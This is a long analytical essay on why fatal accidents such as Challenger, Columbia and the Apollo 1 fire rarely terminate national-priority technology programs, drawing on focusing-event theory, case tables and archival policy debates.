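# Why fatal accidents rarely halt strategically vital technology programs

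## The claim and the cases behind it

Governments fund some technologies because they consider them important to security or national standing. Crewed spaceflight, nuclear submarines, reactors, bombers and launch rockets have all been funded for these reasons at some point, and all have had fatal accidents. In the well-known cases, work usually stops or slows down, someone investigates, engineers and managers change the hardware and the rules, and the program resumes.

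The usual example is the American space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, traced the explosion to a booster rocket's rubber seals (O-rings), which had turned brittle in the cold. It also blamed NASA's managers for overriding technical advice against launching. According to NASA's *35 Years Ago*, the agency then made over 200 changes to the shuttle, gave the crews pressure suits and an escape pole, and flew again on 29 September 1988, 32 months after the accident. More than a million people went to the nearby beaches to watch.

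The general claim is that fatal accidents rarely end a national-priority program, though they often delay and change it. A national-priority program is a technology effort that a government's leaders publicly treat as necessary to security or national standing, and fund accordingly. Programs also end because they cost too much or because something better comes along, so a program that recovers from an accident and loses its funding ten years later is not a counterexample.

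### Four things that can happen to a program

Whether the claim is true depends heavily on what counts as ending a program. People who disagree about whether a program "survived" often have different outcomes in mind.

A *stand-down* is a period after an accident when nobody flies, operates or builds the system but those in charge intend to resume, such as the 32 months after Challenger. *Narrowing* means the program resumes but loses some of its missions, customers or operating practices. It can happen without a stand-down. When the nuclear submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the U.S. Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could go until it understood the loss, but kept them sailing. *Retirement* is a decision to end a system on a set date, often after it has returned to use. In a *termination*, the system stops and the government either drops its mission or gives it to something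 else.

If only termination counts as halting a program, the claim holds for all eight accidents in the table below. Retirement is harder to classify. Within a year of the shuttle Columbia's breakup in 2003, President Bush announced that the shuttle would retire once the International Space Station was complete, and it last flew in 2011. If that counts as halting, the shuttle's second fatal accident did end the program, though slowly. If narrowing a program also counts, the claim is nearly false, because hardly any of these programs resumed exactly as before. The claim about termination is the one worth testing, but retirement should be considered too, because a government that wants to end a program has good reasons to set a distant end date rather than stop abruptly.

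The American nuclear power industry was already in decline when the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, happened in 1979. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones judged that the civilian nuclear option was for practical purposes dead by 1974. American plans for new reactors had shrunk a good deal by the early 1980s, and many people blame the accident. The case shows how easily people can mistake an accident for the cause of a program's end.

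### Accidents as focusing events

Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm that puts an issue on the political agenda a *focusing event*. John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book on how issues reach the attention of the US government (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). He described three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, solutions that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning the public mood, interest groups and the balance of the parties. Policy can change when the three meet, in what he called a window of opportunity. A disaster can open a window by drawing attention to a problem.

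Thomas Birkland, who has done most of the work on disasters in this tradition, narrowed the idea and made it easier to measure. He defined a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, concentrates that harm on a place or a community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. He added "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. Most of the accidents in the table fit the definition easily. The crash of a Long March 3B rocket near Xichang, China, in 1996 fits less well, because the Chinese authorities controlled much of what outsiders could learn about it.

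Birkland has become more cautious about what focusing events do. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he reported that most of them change which issues dominate attention in a policy field. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper he marked as work in progress, he called his earlier theory "rather mechanistic" and argued that an event does not guarantee policy change. It can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it needs what Kingdon called an accompaniment, an idea or worry that already existed.

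His examples show how much this can vary. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. After the attacks of September 2001, it passed the Patriot Act, many of whose provisions had been on conservative wish lists for years, well before the commission on the attacks began its work. Three Mile Island, by contrast, gave the nuclear industry something to defend. In *After Disaster*, a book comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland found that the nuclear industry was much readier to talk to Congress about its accident than the oil industry was to talk about the Exxon Valdez. The nuclear industry had an easier case to make because Three Mile Island had done no visible damage and by all accounts had killed no one, so defenders of nuclear power could present it as proof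 that the backup systems worked.

An accident gives both a program's critics and its defenders a brief opening. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that many windows for major change open and that most close before anyone can use them. Birkland describes how supporters of change hurry while opponents try to slow things down until the alarm fades and the costs of reform become clear. A long stand-down may have the same effect as deliberate delay, even if no one plans it. Birkland's earlier work looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, and both shuttle stand-downs lasted longer than that. By the time NASA asked to fly again, much of the pressure to do something different had probably gone. This is only a partial inference from the dates, since the inquiries reported much sooner.

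The response to a disaster can even enlarge the program involved. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after an event only send more money to existing institutions. NASA's work to return its own shuttle to flight after Columbia cost $1.4 billion, according to Space.com's *NASA Returns to Flight as Discovery Reaches Orbit*.

DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to open windows for policy change, and that experience has to accumulate first. Kingdon had noticed something similar among transport officials, who mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after two dramatic crashes within a year. This might help explain why programs survive isolated accidents. But the program for the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, also survived two fatal crashes eight months apart in 2000.

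### The cases

| Accident | Date | Deaths | Who died | Time to resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Thresher (US nuclear submarine) | 10 Apr 1963 | 129 | 112 Navy officers and sailors, 17 civilian technicians | No full stop; depth limit on all submarines |
| Palomares (US nuclear bomber and tanker collide over Spain) | 17 Jan 1966 | 7 | Air Force crew | No full stop; alert flights over Spain ended |
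| Apollo 1 (fire in a ground test) | 27 Jan 1967 | 3 | Astronauts | 9 to 10 months uncrewed; 20½ months crewed |
| Three Mile Island (US power reactor) | 28 Mar 1979 | 0 | No one | About 1 year for new reactor licenses; 6½ years for the plant's undamaged reactor |
| Challenger (space shuttle) | 28 Jan 1986 | 7 | Crew, including a schoolteacher | 32 months |
| Long March 3B (Chinese rocket) | 15 Feb 1996 | 6 (official) | People on the ground | About 18 months |
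| V-22 Osprey (US military aircraft) | 8 Apr and 11 Dec 2000 | 19 and 4 | Marines | About 17 months after the second crash |
| Columbia (space shuttle) | 1 Feb 2003 | 7 | Crew | Almost 30 months |

The shuttle dates come from NASA's mission histories, including *STS-114* for the return to flight on 26 July 2005 after the Columbia accident. The breakdown of the Thresher dead comes from NAVSEA (2025), the Navy command that builds and maintains its ships. The figures in the Palomares, Long March 3B and V-22 rows, and both intervals for Three Mile Island, are commonly reported but less well sourced. Outside estimates of the Long March toll are well above the official six.

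The last column also measures interruptions in different ways. NASA launched its first crewed Apollo flight on 11 October 1968, which Smithsonian magazine's *The Flight (and Fights) of Apollo 7* (2018) rounds to 21 months after the fire. But the agency had already flown the program's giant Moon rocket without a crew in November 1967 and April 1968, and counting to either of those flights gives a shorter stand-down. The submarine and bomber programs had no general stop to measure. Even so, the length of the interruption plainly does not follow the number of deaths. The Navy kept its submarines at sea after losing 129 people, while the accident that killed nobody kept a reactor shut for six and a half years.

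These eight cases are famous ones, not a random sample. People remember them because the programs were large and visible, and in several instances because the programs recovered and the people in them told the story. Seven of the eight are American. Three are from NASA, and two of those involve the same vehicle, so they are hardly independent of one another. Few cases come from governments that could hide their accidents. Eight survivals out of eight therefore can't be read as a survival rate, but the cases can test explanations. A condition is not essential if a program recovered without it, and it is not enough if a program shrank despite having it.

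### The explanation in five premises

The explanation for these recoveries has five premises, which people tend to treat as one. Any of them could be false while the others are true, and the cases already give some reason to doubt each one.

1. A rival or a deadline makes stopping costly. In 1967 NASA had less than three years left to meet its goal of a Moon landing within the decade, and as the space-history blog Drew Ex Machina (2018) puts it, everything would have to go almost perfectly. Thresher sank less than six months after the Cuban missile crisis. Costs rise further where no *substitute* exists, that is, no other way of doing the same job. Columbia fits this premise poorly, since in 2003 the United States was not racing anyone to do what the shuttle did.

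2. The state controls both the pause and the restart. NASA grounded its own shuttles and NASA flew them again, with the president and Congress behind it. An agency in that position can afford to stop, because it has a fair idea that it will be able to start. At Three Mile Island a private utility ran the plant under a license that a federal regulator could suspend, and Congress had created that regulator less to promote nuclear power than to police it.

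3. An inquiry finds a cause that someone can fix. The O-rings are the model here: a bad joint, a redesign, test firings, a launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, disputes how much this repairs. The "usual remedy", she writes in *Changing NASA* (2006), corrects the technical fault and the individual errors and leaves the organization that produced them as it was. The Columbia investigators concluded that the systemic causes of Challenger had never been fixed. John Uri, a NASA historian, told the Concord Monitor in January 2026 that complacency had crept back over the years. Programs may need only a cause that people believe they have fixed, and perhaps not even that. The submarine Scorpion sank in 1968 for reasons that remain unknown, according to NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), and the Navy went on building and sailing submarines.

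4. Many people profit from continuation. Contractors, their workers and the legislators who represent them all lose if a program ends, and officials can make sure that they are numerous. *Political engineering* is the practice of spreading a program's contracts over many electoral districts so that legislators have reason to defend it. Yet civilian nuclear power also had utilities, builders and investors with a great deal at stake. In 1983 one public utility group in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history, and all that money did not revive the orders for new plants.

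5. The dead had accepted the risk. A *voluntary risk* is a danger that the person exposed has knowingly accepted, as a test pilot does and a bystander does not. A tribute from the U.S. Navy placed the men of Thresher among those "who dare to venture on, or beneath, the trackless waters", and mourning of that kind asks for the work to go on. How well it describes 17 shipyard technicians or a schoolteacher on the shuttle is open to question. It does not describe the people who lived near the launch site at Xichang at all.

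## What it means to survive: the Space Shuttle after Challenger and Columbia

After the Challenger accident, the space shuttle returned to flight but lost most of its customers. The Columbia accident, seventeen years later, led to the shuttle's retirement but left NASA intact. Whether the shuttle "survived" either accident depends on whether the question is about NASA, the vehicle itself, or the jobs it did.

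### One launcher for everything

In 1972 NASA persuaded President Nixon that the shuttle would make trips to orbit cheap and routine. By the mid-1980s, government policy had made it the country's main launcher for astronauts, scientific probes and military satellites, and NASA also sold cargo space on it to private companies and foreign customers. The government planned to stop using most *expendable rockets*, which fly only once, by about 1989. The Air Force never fully trusted this plan and was already buying ten large rockets of its own when Challenger broke up. In *Recovering from the Accident* (2019), the space historian John Logsdon writes that the reviews of 1986 exposed "a high degree of self-delusion" about the shuttle.

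Ten days after the Challenger accident, the National Security Council asked officials from across the government to assess how the loss would affect American launches. In a draft summary dated 19 March, the Interagency Group for Space (1986) advised that the country's broad space goals "should remain unaffected by the accident". Its members thought the growing space activities of the Soviet Union and other countries were a reason to push harder. They did want to change how the country pursued those goals, because the accident had shown the risk of relying almost entirely on the shuttle.

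That reliance made the shuttle's return urgent. While the fleet was grounded, the queue of satellites designed for it grew every month. The officials estimated that manufacturers could not deliver additional expendable rockets before 1988, or a new orbiter (the winged craft that carries the crew) before 1990. These delays also discredited the policy, because a bad seal on one booster had held up military, scientific and commercial payloads together, and the country had no quick alternative after closing down its other options.

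The remaining alternatives then began to fail as well. On 18 April 1986, senior officials meeting to discuss the recovery plan began with the news that an Air Force Titan rocket had blown up that day, about five seconds into its flight. In early May, a Delta rocket's main engine shut down early and the rocket went out of control. It had to be destroyed along with its weather satellite, White House spokesman Larry Speakes (1986) told reporters in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Deliberate Destruction*. The case for expendable rockets that spring was that a country with several launchers can lose one and carry on, since nobody could argue that they were the safe choice.

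### The argument over a fourth orbiter

The CIA's *SIG(Space) Meeting, 18 April 1986* (1986) contains the full interagency report, which set out four plans for recovery. All four began with returning the three surviving orbiters to flight, and none would have ended the shuttle program. Officials compared the plans partly by how many flights the country would lose by 1995, relative to what it had expected before the accident.

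| Plan | Orbiters | More expendable rockets? | Estimated extra cost | Flights lost by 1995, NASA's flight rate | Flights lost by 1995, cautious flight rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery plan | 3 | No | n/a | 69 | 118 |
| New orbiter only | 4 | No | $3.5 billion | 35 | 97 |
| Rockets only | 3 | Yes | $5.1 billion | 22 | 71 |
| Both, orbiter by 1990 | 4 | Yes | $8.1 billion | None | 49 |
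| Both, orbiter by 1991 | 4 | Yes | $8.0 billion | None | 53 |

NASA assumed that four orbiters would work up to 24 flights a year, while most of the group thought 16 was more sensible. Both numbers were far too high. The shuttle had flown nine times in 1985, and that remained its busiest year, according to Scientific American's *Truckin' Up to Low Earth Orbit, Part 2*.

Even on these generous assumptions, buying rockets cleared more of the backlog than buying an orbiter did. Replacing Challenger therefore needed another justification, and several agencies doubted there was one. The White House budget office and the departments of Commerce and Transportation did not commit to a position. Staff who briefed the intelligence agencies' representative wrote that three orbiters would meet the agencies' needs and that the agencies mainly wanted more rockets. The staff thought the country would eventually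 need a replacement but should wait until the Rogers Commission finished. The budget office also wanted to move some of NASA's payloads onto rockets, which the same staff noted would weaken the case for a new orbiter.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Another Shuttle?* argued against replacing Challenger. If four orbiters had been enough to launch nearly all the country's satellites, it argued, three should be enough once the satellites went back to rockets, and $2.8 billion was a high price "just to have another shuttle around".

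This is a good argument, and NASA never really answered it in terms of workload. The interagency group gave a better reply, based on the risk of accidents. With three orbiters, one long repair would leave two, too few to support both the planned space station and the military missions that only the shuttle could fly. Flying three orbiters hard to make up for the missing one would also raise the chance of losing another. NASA did lose another, Columbia, seventeen years after Challenger. It still had three orbiters rather than two because it had built a replacement for Challenger, Endeavour, which first flew in 1992.

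The officials also had a political reason. At a time of publicized Soviet efforts to keep people in space, they wrote, the United States "cannot project an image of hesitancy or faint-heartedness". They wanted the president to commit to a new orbiter before the Rogers Commission reported, and suggested wording that would make the purchase conditional on its recommendations, so that he would not seem to undercut the commission. The budget office objected that similar passages about national leadership in the April report had no analysis behind them.

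At the April meeting the members argued mostly about money and satellites. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, said that all the agencies seemed to support buying both rockets and an orbiter by 1990, but that funding them was a serious problem. The Defense Department refused to find the savings in its own budget. William Graham, NASA's acting head, replied that the government in effect insures itself, so the whole government should pay for the loss. The members also disagreed about how official policy should describe the shuttle. NASA wanted to keep calling it "the primary" launch system, the majority preferred "a key element", and someone suggested "a primary". Graham feared that Congress would take any change as a loss of support.

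### What Reagan kept and what he gave up

Reagan announced on 15 August 1986 that the country would build a fourth orbiter and that NASA would "no longer be in the business of launching private satellites" (Reagan Library, 1986). The shuttle would concentrate on exploration, new technology, and payloads important to national security and foreign policy.

NASA then held 44 contracts to launch commercial satellites. Speakes estimated that the shuttle could carry about 15 of them before the contracts ran out in 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Orders Shuttle, Limits NASA Mission*. The remaining customers would have to find other rockets. This formally ended one of the shuttle's original purposes, paying its own way by carrying commercial cargo. NASA had hoped to keep some of the business, but it welcomed the announcement warmly, presumably because it was getting an orbiter.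 Less than a month later its administrator, James Fletcher, called a fifth orbiter "absolutely imperative", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Seeks Funds to Build Fourth Shuttle* (1986).

The money was easier to get than the agreement. Congress appropriated $272 million to start work on the orbiter. Reagan vetoed a separate NASA bill because it would have created a National Space Council, which he did not want. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Vetoes NASA's Fourth Shuttle Budget* explained that the veto did not affect the orbiter because the 1987 funds were already in place.

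A week before the announcement, the Air Force had given four companies $5 million each to design a medium-sized expendable rocket, which also had to be able to carry commercial satellites. The administration had helped weaken the private launch industry by subsidizing shuttle prices, and was counting on military orders to help revive it. McDonnell Douglas won the competition with the Delta II, which flew from 1989 to 2018.

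In late December Reagan signed the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Directive Number 254* (NSDD-254), which made the new arrangement official. The country would rely on a "balanced mix" of the shuttle and expendable rockets. Both would support critical missions, so that a failure of one would not stop them, and some military satellites would be designed to fly on either. NASA could still launch commercial or foreign satellites that needed astronauts to tend them or mattered to national security or foreign policy.

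Military customers left the shuttle faster than the plans implied. In March the interagency group had written that the Defense Department's commitment to the shuttle should not change, and Reagan's August statement still listed security payloads among the shuttle's jobs. Yet Scientific American reports that Pentagon officials decided after the accident to design their hardware for expendable rockets. According to Logsdon's *Correcting a Policy Mistake* (2019), the shuttle was intended to launch all government payloads and compete for commercial ones, but it ended up carrying almost nothing but NASA's. Logsdon considers the original decision to rely on the shuttle alone a very significant mistake.

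This was a severe narrowing by the definitions used here. NASA kept its shuttle, its astronauts and its plans for a space station, and got a new orbiter, but it lost the satellite business that had justified building the shuttle. In 1986 there was more urgency about ordering hardware than about launching again soon. The Press' *Shuttle launch put back* (1986) reported that NASA did not expect to fly again until 1988, and that a Reagan aide had told reporters in July that there was "no time pressure".

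By the time Columbia broke up, most satellites were flying on other rockets, so grounding the shuttle did not stop the country's launches as it had in 1986. The government had made the shuttle unnecessary for most purposes. The main exception was building the International Space Station, which would eventually be finished.

### How Columbia's loss led to an end date

*Origins of 21st-Century Space Travel* (Asner and Garber 2019), a NASA history, reports that Bush administration officials concluded on 1 February 2003, the day of the Columbia accident, that they could no longer put off major decisions about the space program. The country had now watched the shuttle fail twice, and three orbiters remained.

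NASA had been preparing for such a moment since 1999, when its administrator, Daniel Goldin, set up a team to plan human flights beyond Earth orbit. When the White House opened discussions in 2003, NASA already had goals, spacecraft concepts, justifications and even ideas for publicity. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well, since the Columbia accident opened a window for a plan that was about four years old. But the White House did not simply adopt NASA's plan. Its budget office and its economic and science advisers proposed alternatives, and it resisted any large increase in NASA's budget.

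The shuttle's retirement date came indirectly out of the Columbia accident inquiry. Before Columbia, NASA had moved the planned retirement several times, but never mainly because of the vehicle's physical condition. The Space Review's *The decision to retire the Space Shuttle* explains that the date depended on the prospects of the planned successor. When the government cancelled the X-33, a prototype for a successor, in 2001, NASA effectively moved the shuttle's retirement from 2012 to 2020.

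Some staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, and perhaps some of its members, thought at first that the shuttle should never fly again, but that view faded during the inquiry. The board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) called the shuttle "not inherently unsafe" and supported an early return to flight, as long as safety came first. But it recommended that NASA recertify the shuttle before flying it beyond 2010, which meant examining and approving it again, from its materials up to its complete systems.

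The board's members chose 2010 because they expected NASA to have finished the space station by then. They did not recommend retirement, although The Space Review reports that at least some of them expected recertification to lead to it. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, came close to saying so. "It may not pass, or it may be too expensive," he said of the shuttle, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The recommendation was meant to stop political leaders from extending the shuttle's life by default.

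The board also wrote that the end of the Cold War had removed the most important political support for human spaceflight, and that NASA had had no mission comparable to the Moon landing since the 1970s. It saw no new national vision on the way, but President Bush announced one within five months of the report's publication.

In a speech on 14 January 2004, *Remarks at the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, Bush (2004) promised to return the shuttle to flight as soon as it was safe, use it chiefly to finish the International Space Station by 2010, and then retire it. A new crew vehicle would carry people by 2014, and Americans would return to the Moon by 2020. His two main reasons for this sequence were that the United States had obligations to 15 international partners on the station and that it had not developed a new vehicle for human exploration in nearly a quarter of a century.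 He presented the retirement as the end of nearly 30 years of service and did not call the shuttle too dangerous to keep.

Money was at least as important. Bush asked Congress for only about $1 billion in new funds over five years, and another $11 billion would be moved from within NASA's existing budget. Time's *President George W. Bush delivers a major address on U.S. space programs* reported that NASA wanted a firm 2010 date so it could divert the shuttle's and station's money to the new project. A fiftieth-anniversary volume from NASA also describes phasing out the shuttle as the way to fund the plan. According to The Space Review, the administration's exact reasons are unclear, and it may have wanted to retire the shuttle anyway.

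In 1986, Reagan's officials had no American way to put people into orbit other than the shuttle, and they expected none before the late 1990s. When Bush spoke, the shuttle fleet was grounded, but Russia's Soyuz capsules were keeping the space station staffed. The astronaut Michael Foale, who was living there with a Russian cosmonaut, had just introduced him from orbit. Soyuz could replace the shuttle for carrying crews, but not for carrying the large parts needed to finish the station.

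### Twenty-two more flights and a long gap

Columbia's last mission was the program's 113th, according to Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large*. NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times between July 2005 and July 2011, for a total of 135 missions, without another death. It flew about three times a year, half the average rate of the years before the accident. Problems on the first of these flights delayed the next until 2006.

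All but one of the 22 flights after Columbia went to the space station, where astronauts could inspect an orbiter's heat shield and take shelter if it was badly damaged. The exception was a mission to repair the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had cancelled it as too risky, and his successor, Michael Griffin, restored it after public pressure. For that flight, NASA kept Endeavour, the orbiter that critics in 1986 had called unnecessary, ready on a launch pad to rescue the crew.

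Setting a retirement date also affected the repairs. According to a status report on SpaceRef, events had largely overtaken some of the board's recommendations, especially once the president had decided to retire the shuttle. Another SpaceRef status report treats the 2010 date as an opportunity to reconsider whether NASA should carry out every recommendation in full. This is reasonable budgeting, since an expensive safety improvement benefits fewer flights when retirement is near. But the people on the last flights may be riding on a system that nobody has much reason to keep improving.

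The shuttle made its last landing in July 2011, a year late because of delays and an added mission. Bush's plan had already accepted a gap of up to four years before the new American vehicle carried a crew. The gap grew because the replacement program, Constellation, never received enough money. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Space Shuttle* (Lambright, 2011), the Obama administration found the program at least $3 billion short and years behind, and cancelled it in February 2010. Congress objected, and the two sides reached a compromise in which NASA would build a new deep-space capsule and a heavy rocket, and private companies would take over trips to the station.

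Until those companies were ready, American astronauts could reach the station only by buying seats on Soyuz. This dependence caused worry almost at once, when a Russian rocket carrying cargo to the station failed in 2011. The gap lasted nearly nine years, more than three times as long as the stand-down after Challenger, and ended in May 2020, when a capsule built by the private company SpaceX carried two NASA astronauts into orbit.

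### Was it a delayed termination?

There is a strong case from Columbia that accidents do end programs. Before the accident, NASA planned to fly the shuttle until 2020. Afterwards it planned to stop in 2010, a date that came from the accident inquiry. The loss of a successor in 2001 had delayed the shuttle's retirement by eight years, but when Constellation, a later successor program, collapsed in 2010, the shuttle still retired in 2011. Columbia seems to have broken the link between the shuttle's life and the readiness of its replacement.

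In *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019), NASA engineer Harry Jones writes that the shuttle program ended because people came to accept that the shuttle's design was too risky to keep flying. His explanation has some support in O'Keefe's caution about Hubble, but it doesn't fit the board's judgment that the shuttle was not inherently unsafe, and it leaves out the financial reasons for ending the program.

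Although the shuttle was retired, the Columbia accident arguably did not halt US human spaceflight. NASA and the space station continued, and the White House's *A Renewed Spirit of Discovery* (2004) restated the government's commitment to human spaceflight. Astronauts kept flying throughout the gap in US launches, though on Russian spacecraft. The shuttle's retirement in 2011 came nine years before the 2020 target, but only one year before 2012, the date NASA had planned on until 2001.

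Jones puts the shuttle's realistic risk at roughly one fatal failure in 100 flights. If that risk applied to all 22 flights after Columbia, and the repairs made no difference, NASA was accepting about a one-in-five chance of losing a third crew before it finished the station. A government that only wanted to let some time pass before closing the program would have had little reason to take that chance.

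It is therefore about half right to call Columbia a "delayed termination". The accident largely explains why the shuttle stopped when it did, which a count of immediate cancellations would miss. But the program had also already lost its satellite launches and its Cold War rival, its one remaining major job was due to end within a few years, and budget officials had other uses for its money. After Challenger, the shuttle still had a Soviet rival and a long queue of payloads, and Reagan bought another orbiter.

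If NASA had finished the International Space Station before the Columbia accident in 2003, the shuttle might never have flown again, because it would have had very little left to do that was worth a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing its crew.

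## A rival and a deadline: the Apollo 1 fire

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon, and bringing him home safely, before the decade was out. The Soviet Union had put the first person into orbit six weeks earlier. Kennedy had already asked whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon and back, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

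The idea that a rival or a deadline makes a program harder to stop depends on public promises like this one. Anyone who proposes stopping must also accept losing to a named rival, and a deadline lets people count the months lost to a stand-down. If this is right, a program should recover from an accident while the promise is outstanding and become easier to cut once leaders have kept it. Apollo allows a test of both predictions because NASA was still working toward Kennedy's deadline when the fire killed three astronauts, and the program continued for more than three years after the first landing.

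### The fire

On the evening of 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight, which NASA planned to launch on 21 February. They were strapped into their spacecraft on top of the rocket. Nobody had classed the test as dangerous, partly because the rocket had no fuel in it.

Technicians had sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, a little above normal air pressure. In space the cabin would have held oxygen at only 5 pounds per square inch. Many things that burn slowly in air burn fiercely in dense oxygen, and the cabin contained a lot of nylon, foam and other flammable material. The investigating board never proved what started the fire. According to NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the most likely cause was an electrical arc near the floor on the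 left side, where power wiring ran between the oxygen panel and the equipment that controlled the cabin's air.

The fire heated the gas in the sealed cabin, and the rising pressure held the inward-opening inner hatch shut. Even without a fire, the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire, and the fire used up the oxygen about ten seconds later, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). The men had lost consciousness from toxic gases by then or soon afterwards. Rescuers needed nearly five minutes to get the hatches off. The first firemen arrived after about nine minutes and the first doctor after about twelve.

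The engineers had reasons for most of these choices. NASA had flown its earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules in pure oxygen without a fire. It had rejected a quick-opening hatch because one might open by accident in space, and a fire extinguisher because its fumes could poison the crew. All of this depended on removing every possible source of a spark. In September 1966, a manager at General Electric, a NASA contractor, had warned the head of the Apollo spacecraft office about fires on the ground, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history of the program. The investigators also found careless work. North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, had delivered it to NASA with 113 significant engineering changes outstanding, and someone had left a wrench socket inside.

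### What the repairs cost

NASA replaced the two inner hatches with a single one that opened outward in five seconds. Engineers ran more than 3,000 laboratory tests on over 500 materials and replaced the nylon cloth with glass fiber and other fire-resistant materials. On the launch pad they filled the cabin with a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen, then switched gradually to pure oxygen after liftoff. They also strengthened the plumbing, protected the wiring, gave the crew emergency oxygen masks, and classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. Time's *Fireproofing Apollo* quoted George Low, who took over the spacecraft program in April, as saying that by winter NASA "probably won't be able to even start a fire when we try".

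The work was cheap compared with the program. In May 1967 NASA raised its estimate of Apollo's total cost by $472 million, to $23.2 billion, an increase of about 2 percent. Two years later George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, put the direct cost at $410 million. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the Senate committee attributed most of the $472 million to the longer schedule, while Mueller attributed his figure mainly to changes in the spacecraft.

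The delay was harder to estimate. In May 1967 Mueller expected the first crewed flight in about March 1968. NASA later moved it to May 1968 and then to that summer. The flight, Apollo 7, took off in October 1968, almost 20 months later than planned before the fire.

In November 1967, Webb admitted to the Senate committee that the redesigned spacecraft included improvements that NASA had known about at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of flammable material as an example. The deadline had therefore helped to keep a known safety improvement out of the spacecraft, and NASA made the change only after the accident had disrupted the schedule anyway.

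### Congress and the Phillips Report

NASA's administrator, James Webb, kept the technical inquiry inside the agency, and congressional leaders agreed to hold back until it finished. The Senate committee held a closed hearing on 7 February and then published the transcript. A House subcommittee waited until April, when the investigators reported.

The hearings became more hostile because of a document from 1965. Late that year Major General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo program, took a team into North American Aviation, which was building the command module (the crew's cabin) and the second stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. Both were late and over budget. Phillips told the company's president, Leland Atwood, that he "could not find a substantive basis for confidence in future performance". NASA's *Phillips Report* states that North American's estimate for ten rocket stages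 had more than tripled, its quality was below NASA's standards, and it was shipping hardware that still needed thousands of hours of work. The team also thought the company could do a better job with fewer people.

Senator Walter Mondale of Minnesota asked about this review on 27 February after a tip from a reporter. NASA initially denied that the report existed, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. In April Atwood told a House subcommittee that Phillips had not given his company a copy of any report. In May both NASA and the company were describing the review as a major effort, and Mondale accused them of a "semantic waltz" over whether Phillips had written a report or only some notes. By then Congress had obtained the text from an unofficial source.

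It is unclear whether the report and the fire were connected. NASA's witnesses said they were not. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy pointed out that the spacecraft that burned had been on North American's production line during Phillips's visit, and that some of his conclusions resembled those of the accident investigators, but they did not claim a causal link.

Anyone who wanted to stop Apollo now had plenty of arguments. Three men were dead, and NASA had misled Congress about a contractor it knew was in trouble. Time's *Back to the Job* reported that Webb had also admitted overruling his own evaluators in 1961, when they preferred another company, Martin. Some reporters speculated that NASA might ground the program.

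Yet none of the critics on the Senate committee asked for that. Mondale accused NASA of evasiveness and of patronizing Congress, but he wrote that he generally agreed with the committee's report, which mainly recommended continuing toward the Moon. In the House, John Wydler, who considered himself one of NASA's harshest critics, told Webb on 10 May that he was now getting "more criticism than you deserve".

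People lost their jobs instead. Low replaced Joseph Shea as head of the spacecraft program, and Apollo's mission director resigned. At North American, William Bergen, who came from Martin, replaced the head of the division that built the spacecraft. NASA also hired Boeing to check how the parts of the program fitted together. But it kept North American as a contractor, and in June 1967, five months after the fire, it authorized buying three more spacecraft from it, according to Apollo Explorer's chronology *The Apollo Spacecraft*.

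Congress was less generous with NASA as a whole. For the fiscal year that began in July 1967, it gave the agency $511 million less than the president had requested, but only $50 million of the cut fell on Apollo. Even before the fire, Congress had sharply cut the funding requested for Apollo Applications, a plan to use the Moon rockets and spacecraft for other work once the landings had begun. *Assuming Everything Goes Perfectly Well*, an account of the press conference NASA held to promote the plan on the day before the fire, reports that the Johnson administration had sought $270 million for it the previous year and received $80 million. Leaders in Congress had cited the rising cost of the war in Indochina. So Congress was already treating the promised landing differently from NASA's other plans.

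### From the fire to the Moon

Before the fire, NASA's schedule showed a possible landing by the end of 1968, a year before Kennedy's deadline. That was probably optimistic. The lunar module, which would carry two astronauts down to the surface, was late and had an unstable engine, and the Saturn V's second stage had been through a difficult year of testing. The rest of the program had time to catch up while North American rebuilt the command module, so the fire delayed the landing much less than it delayed the first crewed flight.

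The Soviet program also had a fatal accident. On 24 April 1967 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his new spacecraft, Soyuz 1, failed to open properly. Webb responded by asking whether cooperation between the two countries could have saved the lives already lost. The Soviet Union did not launch another crew until October 1968, so for about a year and a half the United States could pause its crewed flights without Soviet crews pulling ahead, although few Americans could have known at the time how long the interruption would last.

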